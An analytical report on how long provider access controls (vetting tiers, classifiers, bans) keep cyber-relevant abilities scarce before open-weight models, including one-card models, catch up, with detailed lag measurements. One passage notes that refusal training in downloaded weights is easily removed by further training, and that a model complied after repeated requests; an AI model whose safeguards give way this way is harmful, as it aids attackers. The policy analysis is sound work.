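# How much time access controls on hosted AI models buy before equal models run on a home computer

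## What access controls do, and what a model on a home computer escapes

Access controls are a provider's rules about who may use its AI model and for what. The developers of the strongest language models (programs that write text and computer code on request) can impose such rules because the models run on company servers and users reach them only over the internet. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and, with a capable enough machine, run without permission. A control on a hazardous ability, such as breaking into other people's computers, therefore stops restricting people with large machines once a downloadable model has the same ability, and many more people once such a model can run on a home computer.

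### The round trip through a provider's servers

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests. Either way, the request goes to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back its answer. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that all its abilities depend on, never leave the provider's machines.

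This arrangement lets the provider act at every step. It can ask for identity documents before opening an account. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan the traffic and cut off answers the model would otherwise give. It can save exchanges and search them for misuse, ban a user, or switch the model off for everyone.

In cybersecurity, where the same skills serve attack and defence, providers have used these powers to give some users more access than others. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) contrasts two early schemes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release. OpenAI opened its restricted tools to a larger group and gave more capable tools to users who passed stricter verification.

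Anthropic has since adopted tiers as well. Its ordinary customers can have a model review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but Anthropic warns them that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or the testing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Anyone who needs more has to apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company reorganised into three tiers in October 2026:

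- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply. They need an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 approved users. Applicants have to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and to show evidence of real security work, for instance an industry accreditation or testers with professional certificates.
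- Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Some rules apply in every tier. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and may narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees a violation. It requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. It does not yet accept applications for products that would let a participant's own customers prompt the model directly, which stops approved customers from passing on their access in this way.

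The restrictions can sit almost entirely outside the model. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted users, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky fields. If the model's parameters were public, anyone could run it without those safeguards.

The practical effect of a tier is harder to establish, because the figures come from the providers. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. Individuals can get Blue access with identity verification, a paid plan and a physical security key, but Red is normally open only to organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's own figures for a set of requests typical of defenders who analyse code and look for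 vulnerabilities. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, or 2.0% when the user had Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify these figures, but if they are roughly right, the checks an individual can pass make little difference on requests of this kind.

Access to a hosted model can also be withdrawn. According to notices on Anthropic's Mythos page, Mythos 5 became unavailable to customers, and the company later restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government gave its approval. Nobody could have withdrawn the model if its file had already been on thousands of private disks.

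### What a release of the weights removes for good

An open-weight model has parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compares such models with hosted ones and describes what the developer gives up at release. The developer can no longer monitor all copies for misuse, run classifiers on all the traffic, ban a user, fix a safeguard that proves weak, or withdraw the model. People copy the file and pass it on, and AISI regards the loss of control as permanent.

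Refusal training is one safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on a home computer, at least at first. But a user who has the parameters can train the model further, and AISI notes that this often removes the refusals easily. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

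These losses come with benefits for users of open weights, who can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to a specialized task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

A developer that delays releasing a model's weights has all the controls of a hosted provider until the release. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had grown sharply in training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai sold access through its own API while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after launch. The article contrasts this temporary safeguard with the standing registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

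### Whether the file fits

A downloaded model is of little use until some machine can run it, and the usual obstacle is memory. Language models run fast on graphics cards (GPUs), whose chips perform very many simple calculations at once, but only if the card can hold the model in its own memory. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a top gaming card, has 24 gigabytes (GB). Its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32. The requirement follows from a short formula:

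memory in bytes = (number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB, twice what the larger, 32 GB card holds. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 16 GB, half the card's memory. A model with 320 billion parameters still takes 160 GB at 4 bits, five times what the card holds.

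Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a smaller set of values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, and 4 bits only 16. In a typical 4-bit scheme, the software divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of the 16 steps on that scale. Real files are larger than the formula predicts because the scales take up space and many formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The programmer Simon Willison gives sizes for a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen laboratory (Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*). The full version is 55.6 GB, compared with the 54 GB the formula predicts. The "4-bit" version he ran is 16.8 GB, compared with a predicted 13.5 GB, so it uses about 5 bits per parameter.

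Rounding also loses information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treated 4 bits as the norm when it studied consumer cards in August 2025, and cautioned that compressing further tends to reduce output quality significantly.

A model also needs memory beyond its weights. As it writes, it keeps intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read or written so far, in what is called the key-value cache. Epoch assumed a text of about 8,000 tokens, which needs a cache of roughly 7 GB, plus 2 GB for the software. With weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, that leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on the 24 GB card and about 40 billion on the 32 GB card. Longer texts leave room for fewer parameters. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens, for which Epoch estimates a cache of about 16 GB. By the same arithmetic,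 the 32 GB card then has room for only about 25 billion parameters. This limit is rough because there are ways to shrink the cache, but a serious cyberattack involves long, many-step work, for which a home card's memory is most limiting.

Many large open models seem easier to run on a home computer than their size suggests, because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, most of the parameters sit in separate groups (the experts), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists that model, a smaller sibling of GLM-5.3, at 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active for each token. GLM-5.3 itself has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, according to documentation from the cloud company Vultr.

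GLM-5.3-Flash does about as much arithmetic per token as a model of 18 billion parameters would. But all 320 billion parameters have to stay quickly accessible, because the next token may need different experts and the router picks them only when the model gets there. A user can keep some of the parameters in the computer's ordinary memory and move them to the graphics card as needed, but this slows the model down, often by a lot.

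| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Fits a 32 GB card at 4 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | No |

The sizes in the table come from the formula and leave out working memory.

### A server, a rented machine, a card at home

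Whether someone can run a downloaded model unobserved depends on the machine, but people who argue about open models often assume that anyone who can download one can do so.

The first case is an organisation that runs a large open-weight model on its own server. At 4 bits, the weights of GLM-5.3 alone would fill twelve 32 GB cards. A company, a university, a state or a rich criminal group can buy hardware of that class. It needs money and skill to run the model, but not permission, and no outsider sees what the model does.

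Renting removes most of the expense. A user can hire a machine by the hour and load the weights onto it, or pay a company that already runs the model behind an API. AISI's testers reached the open models through hosts other than the developers. But renting puts a company back between the user and the model. That company can close the user's account and has their payment details, and if it runs the model itself, it can also screen requests. It decides how closely to supervise its customers, and a customer it turns away can take the same weights elsewhere. I would count renting as an intermediate case, because the developer's controls are gone and the rental company may or may not have replaced them.

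A one-card model, small enough for a single consumer GPU, runs without a server room or rented hardware. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small coding tasks. He ran it on either an Apple desktop or a machine with an RTX 5090, with his coding tool in offline mode. No provider can ban a user or read logs of their activity in that setup.

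Work can take much longer on a home computer than with a hosted model. When the next model in the Qwen series appeared in August 2026, the programming blog Pedal Assist Coding tried it on an Apple desktop and found that some work took 15 to 20 times as long as with Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet, largely because the model wrote so many tokens before answering. Such delays matter less to someone who can leave a machine running overnight than to a programmer waiting at a desk.

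People can also run models at home that need more than 32 GB of memory. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes running a 125-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer with far more memory than a gaming card. The quantized files he used were 72.5 and 78.9 GB. One consumer card is a convenient measure of hardware that nobody supervises, but it somewhat understates what a determined private person can run.

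The length of the delay depends on the machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists measured delays ranging from an average of three or four months for open models of any size to as much as a year for those that fit consumer hardware. AISI calls this delay preparation time, in which defenders who can use the strongest hosted models may act before the same abilities circulate without safeguards. The controls prevent harm if defenders use that time to fix what attackers would have exploited; otherwise, the same attacks may come later.

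## How the lag of open models is defined and measured

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones range from about two to ten months, and the same model can be two months behind by one estimate and eight by another. The estimates are based on different tests and different rules for when one model has caught up with another.

### One score, two dates

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To measure a lag they pick a score, look up the day a hosted model first reached it and the day an open-weight model first did, and subtract:

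lag at score s = date of the first open-weight model to reach s − date of the first hosted model to reach s

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, which set record scores on several benchmarks. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that beat several of those scores. The lag for the scores R1 beat was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

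On other tests, R1 had not caught up with o1-preview. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined several benchmarks of the period into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points behind. By this measure, open models did not catch up until DeepSeek revised R1 in late May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview was released.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. R1 scores higher than o1-preview on this index, 139.7 to 135.8. The lag therefore depends on the test as well as the score.

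### Capability thresholds

For misuse, the relevant score is a capability threshold, the fixed level of ability at which a particular misuse becomes feasible. Suppose an attacker needs a model that can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Access controls stop protecting against this misuse once the first open-weight model can do it, even if hosted models have become much better by then.

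An open-weight model can be well behind the frontier (the best score of any publicly known model) and still be past the threshold. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026. It scored about five ECI points below the best hosted model at the time, but higher than every hosted model in Epoch's table from before March 2026. Moonshot published the weights some time after the launch, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. From then on, people could use a downloaded file to attempt any misuse that needed only the general ability of a hosted model from the previous winter.

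A general index is not enough to identify such a threshold, because it mixes many skills and a given misuse needs a few of them in a combination the index was not built to measure. The general lag is a first estimate, useful mainly where nobody has measured the specific skill.

### Looking back and looking ahead

An analyst can assign the 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 to the release date of either model. If it is assigned to January 2025, when R1 appeared, it is a backward-looking lag, the time since a hosted model first reached the same scores. A forward-looking lag is instead assigned to September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, and measures how long open models took to match the frontier of that date.

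The forward-looking lag for today's frontier would help anyone deciding how to use the delay, but it is not yet known because no open-weight model has caught up with that frontier. For now, an analyst can know only the backward-looking lag and a minimum for each wait that is still running. Epoch AI's ECI scores as of 1 September 2026 show how easily the two lags can be confused. The table lists six successive record-holders among hosted models and the time from each to Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to overtake any of them.

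| Hosted model | Released | ECI | Lag until an open-weight model matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 7.9 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | unmatched after 5.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | unmatched after 4.3 months |
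| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | unmatched after 2.8 months |

In the completed rows alone, the lag falls from 7.9 months to 5.3 across less than three months of hosted releases. This fall is an artefact, because one open-weight release ended all three waits on the same day, so hosted models that came out later had shorter waits. The rows for models still unmatched would correct the impression, but they have no final value yet. GPT-5.4 Pro had already gone unmatched for longer than GPT-5.3 Codex did. Statisticians call such unfinished waits censored. Leaving them out makes recent lags look short, because only short recent waits can have ended already.

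Dating each lag by the release of the open-weight model that ended it removes this bias. All three completed waits then count as lags of July 2026, and analysts can compare them fairly with earlier ones, such as those that ended in July 2025. But this method detects changes late. If hosted models extended their lead this month, the figure would not show it until open-weight models matched this month's scores or clearly failed to.

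The table also shows that a single release has several lags. K3 jumped from the level of GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model before it, past three hosted record-holders at once. Measured at K3's own score, which GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first to exceed, the lag was 4.4 months. For a misuse whose threshold happened to lie at 153 points, it was almost eight. (K3's weights came later than its launch, so all of these are slight underestimates.)

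### Epoch's averages

The most quoted general figures come from two studies of the ECI. For the first, published in October 2025, Epoch AI plotted two lines over time, one for the best score of any model to date and one for the best score of any open-weight model to date. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines at a given score. From January 2023 onwards, it averaged 3.5 months over the scores where both lines exist, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounds the average to three months in its headline.

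The lag varies widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But for a few weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B rated level with the best hosted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That lasted until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September.

In the second study, Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October. That may be right, but the first study averaged over scores and the second over days, and the new figure lies inside the first study's confidence interval.

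The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Every ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of test results, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. To allow for this, Epoch AI redraws its benchmark results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates all the scores from each redraw. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it scores lower in the other 95%. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

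Both rules are valid. The generous rule gives the date when open models may have caught up with hosted ones, and the strict rule gives the later date when they probably have. The generous rule is the cautious choice for planning defences because it gives the shorter lag.

The strict rule is also sensitive to small changes in scores. In the scores Epoch AI used in May 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had 149.9 points, just below GPT-5's 150.0, so at its release in April it trailed GPT-5 by eight months. By September, Epoch AI had more results and had revised GLM-5.1's score to 150.9. This one-point increase put it above GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The first hosted model ahead of it was now Gemini 3 Pro, released 4.6 months earlier, so the measured lag fell by more than three months.

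### Months and points

Epoch also measures the gap vertically, as the difference in points on a given day. It found an average gap of 7 points in the first study (90% confidence interval 0 to 14) and 8 points in the second (7 to 11). For comparison, the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is about 8 points.

Roughly, the two measures are linked by the speed of the frontier:

gap in points ≈ frontier's speed in points per month × lag in months

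Epoch AI puts that speed at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A four-month lag equals 2 points at the slower speed and 4.7 at the faster one, so open developers could stay four months behind and still fall further behind in ability. The formula also suggests that the strict rule fits the data better than the generous one, because a gap of 8 points at 14 points a year corresponds to almost seven months, which is closer to six than to four.

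Over short periods, the gap in points and the lag in time can change by very different amounts, because the frontier moves in jumps. On 22 April 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.0, and the hosted record was 158.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the next day, which widened the gap from 7.6 points to 10.7, while the backward-looking lag of K2.6 grew by only one day. In a month with no releases, the gap in points stays the same while the lag grows by a month.

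For a fixed capability threshold, the relevant measure is the lag in months, because that is how long controls on hosted models can keep the ability scarce. The gap in points indicates how much stronger a defender with the best hosted model is than an attacker with the best open one. A lead of a few months gives the defender a larger advantage when the frontier moves fast.

### The same model, two months behind or eight

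The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro when it came out in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's written claims were more modest than its choice of benchmarks. The company acknowledges a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

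Other measures give both shorter and longer lags. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb measured the lag from the earliest hosted model that scored at least as high on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. By this measure, V4 Pro lagged by only 2.2 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the next leading open-weight model and again reports an older equivalent than the developer did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.8, released less than a month earlier. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

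| Yardstick | DeepSeek V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results or claims | about 2 months | 0.6 to 2 months (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Agentic benchmarks, from Cloutier and colleagues | not given | 6 months |
| ECI, strict rule, from Epoch AI's scores | 8.5 months | 6.9 months |
| CAISI's tests | about 8 months | about 6 months |

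The ECI row is calculated from Epoch's published scores, and noise affects it as it did GLM-5.1. V4 Pro scored less than one point below GPT-5. If that difference is noise, the lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro and is 5.2 months.

To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from the design of school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ, each task j gets a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

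probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Because the method estimates difficulties along with abilities, it can place models on one scale even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

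CAISI is a government body comparing its own country's industry with a rival's, and outsiders cannot check a test it does not publish. In its favour, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. However, it compares American models with Chinese ones, which is not quite the same as comparing hosted models with open ones, although the leading open-weight models of this period were mostly Chinese.

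### Tests the developers have not seen

Two software tests in CAISI's set suggest that the difference comes from whether the test tasks are public. SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks anyone can read, tests whether a model can fix real faults in well-known programs. V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, requires a model to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GPT-5.5 was 7 percentage points ahead of V4 Pro on the public test and 34 points ahead on the private one.

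Researchers who compared open and hosted models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found the same split on a larger scale. The most recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually one for every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first hosted model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. If the same pair of models accounted for several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted the pair once. They discarded a crossing if the benchmark had never tested an important model that would probably have crossed sooner. This left about 110 crossings.

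The most natural explanation is that developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks. Questions and answers published online end up in training data unless the developer filters them out. Developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark. Both raise a model's score more than its ability. Developers of hosted models can do the same, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open models do it more aggressively. A company that offers its model as a free download has little besides published scores to advertise with, whereas the large hosted providers also learn from paying customers' everyday use.

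However, the private tests also differ from the public ones in difficulty. They include research-level mathematics, visual puzzles and long programming jobs, while the public group includes old school-mathematics and multiple-choice tests on which every good model scores near the maximum. Such tests cannot show much of a gap between models. In CAISI's results, for example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition problems. All three benchmarks that the 17-benchmark study classes as reasoning are private, so its data cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of difficulty. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified allow a fairer comparison, because both test programming and these models score near the maximum on neither, but they are only one pair of tests.

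The private figures still seem the better guide to misuse, because someone attacking a real network gives the model a problem that no benchmark contains.

### Errors in both directions

Some of the lag on private tests may come from the way people run open-weight models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid the developer's servers in China and rent the model from another host that promises to keep no data. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its scores, which makes the lag look longer, particularly on private tests. Such faults cannot explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce scores the developers had published. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so a tester with a generic set-up would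 have underrated the model.

Luck also lengthens the measured lag. Scores vary a little from run to run, and the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that scored above its usual level. Most benchmarks test more hosted models than open ones, which gives hosted models more chances to cross early by luck. Hosted developers may also have had some exposure to the questions on two of the private benchmarks, since OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems and testers had sent the ARC-AGI puzzles to hosted models through their APIs. If that exposure raised the hosted models' scores, it also made their crossing dates earlier.

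Counting models that hosted developers have not released would, by contrast, lengthen the measured lag. The frontier in these studies is the best publicly known score, and a company may have had a better model for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a wait of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Mythos, the model on which they base that estimate, finished training in mid-February 2026. Lags measured from the end of training would be several months longer than any in the tables above. Epoch's list has no score for Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. CAISI did test it and found it ahead of every other model in its comparison on both software tests.

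The right starting point for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. Outsiders first get access to an ability at public release. Defenders with early access can start sooner, so their lead over an attacker who waits for the weights is longer than the published lag.

Benchmarks of either kind may also miss what makes a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their selection of tests for agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). Taken literally, this result implies a lag of five weeks behind the top of the frontier. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better and partly because they do not trust public benchmarks to represent real tasks.

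### Whether the lag is shrinking

The 17-benchmark study found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch's scores show the same low point. On the ECI, R1 trailed o1, the first hosted model with a higher score, by only 34 days.

yaroslavvb gets nearly the opposite history from the Artificial Analysis index. There the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a few weeks before R1, and then tightened to between two and three and a half months. The peak looks doubtful. The index applies today's hard tests to old models, which score close to zero on them, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of models near the floor is noisy. On the ECI, V3 was only about 3.5 months behind.

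Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first hosted model of each. They report that this lag halves with every era. This result depends on just three eras and on which hosted model they chose as the first of each. For the agent era they chose Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which would be a much smaller drop from the previous era's 8.5 months.

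The kind of task may explain part of the conflict. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post from an AI company, repeats the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two while most of the others grew moderately. If that is correct, an index weighted toward coding will show open models catching up, and one weighted toward reasoning will show them falling behind. Coding is also where developers compete hardest and train most directly for the tests, so some of the fall may be due to the public-benchmark effect.

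Epoch AI had not repeated its general study by late November 2026, but it had measured the lag in two narrower abilities. In September it found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a new test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for it. In October Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

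## The lag of models that fit on one consumer graphics card

A private user with one gaming card waits longer for a given ability than an organisation that can run the largest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one such card match the frontier's performance 6 to 12 months later. Models of this size released in 2026 scored about 5 to 11 months behind the frontier, depending on the index.

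### Epoch's study of gaming cards

Epoch AI counted a model as able to run on one consumer graphics card only if it fit entirely in the card's own memory. The limit was 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 at the time.

Epoch then collected scores on four measures. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions from a wider range of subjects. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several tests. On LM Arena, users ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes are used to calculate an Elo rating for each model, as in chess.

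For each measure, Epoch fitted a straight line through the best one-card scores over time and another through the best scores of any model. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena Elo | 12.4 months |

These are not four independent results, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

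The LM Arena figure probably overstates the lag at the time of the study. The figure is an average that includes the weak small models of 2023, and the lag was shrinking, since one-card models were gaining 125 Elo points a year and frontier models 80. A Qwen model from 29 July 2025 has the best one-card rating in Epoch's data, 1,382. The first hosted model in the data to exceed that rating was OpenAI's o1, released 7.8 months earlier. That lag is close to those on the other three measures.

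OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. It scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, and no earlier model in Epoch's data had scored above 62%. On 15 July 2025, 222 days (7.3 months) later, the South Korean laboratory LG AI Research released EXAONE 4.0 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that fits on a gaming card and scored 74%. The one-point difference is about two of the test's 198 questions. EXAONE scored 82% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 84% for o1, and 51 on the Intelligence Index of the time, compared with 52 for o1.

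Epoch warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its data contain a likely example. Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as a 33-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had released six months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, however, the Tencent model scored 52% and the DeepSeek model 74%, so judging the Tencent model by GPQA Diamond alone would overrate it. Tencent may have trained it for questions like those in GPQA Diamond, or a model of that size may hold too little knowledge for MMLU-Pro.

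Requiring everything to fit on the card lengthens the estimated lag. Epoch thought that allowing slower answers or heavier compression would shorten it modestly.

### One-card models in 2026

As of early December 2026, Epoch AI's list of recent publications, *Our latest work*, includes no newer edition of the study. A current lag therefore has to be calculated from the scores of individual models, all taken from the same edition of the same index. In November 2026, for instance, Epoch changed how it calculates the ECI, which can change a model's score even though the model is the same.

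The edition that Epoch AI used in May 2026 to compare open and hosted models includes Qwen 3.5 Flash. This is Alibaba's hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Alibaba also publishes a model of this size and design as open weights. Its size is within Epoch's limit for the RTX 5090. If the downloadable version is as capable as the hosted one, the lag follows in three steps:

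1. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out on 25 February 2026 and scores 144.9.
2. The first hosted model clearly above that score was OpenAI's o3, at 147.3, released on 16 April 2025.
3. The difference is 315 days, or 10.3 months.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a borderline case. In a later edition, Epoch AI gives it 144.6 points and a release date of 31 March 2025. If it counts as the first model at this level, the lag is 10.9 months.

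The uncertainty is much larger than this difference. Epoch's interval for the Qwen model runs from 141.0, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, to 151.4, above GPT-5 from August. Epoch also tests few small open models, so an earlier one that it did not test may have reached 144.9, in which case the true lag is shorter. Google's Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models released on 2 April 2026, does not change the estimate, because Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives 144 points both to the Qwen model and to a Google open-weight model with that release date.

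Artificial Analysis gives shorter lags. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 27B 42 points on the company's index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, has 39 points, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. Qwen3.5 27B came out on 25 February 2026, 6.6 months after GPT-5, according to Design for Online's catalogue page *Qwen*. The lag at 42 points may be longer, because an older hosted model may have reached that score before GPT-5.

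Alibaba took the next large step on 14 August 2026, when it released Qwen3.8 27B. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. According to yaroslavvb's measurements, GLM-5.2 trailed hosted models by 3.4 months on this index when it came out on 16 June. Qwen3.8 27B followed 59 days later, so its lag is about 5.3 months if the one-point gap is ignored. Published scores for the same model can differ by more than one point. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, for example, gives GLM-5.2 51 points, while Willison's comparison implies 53.

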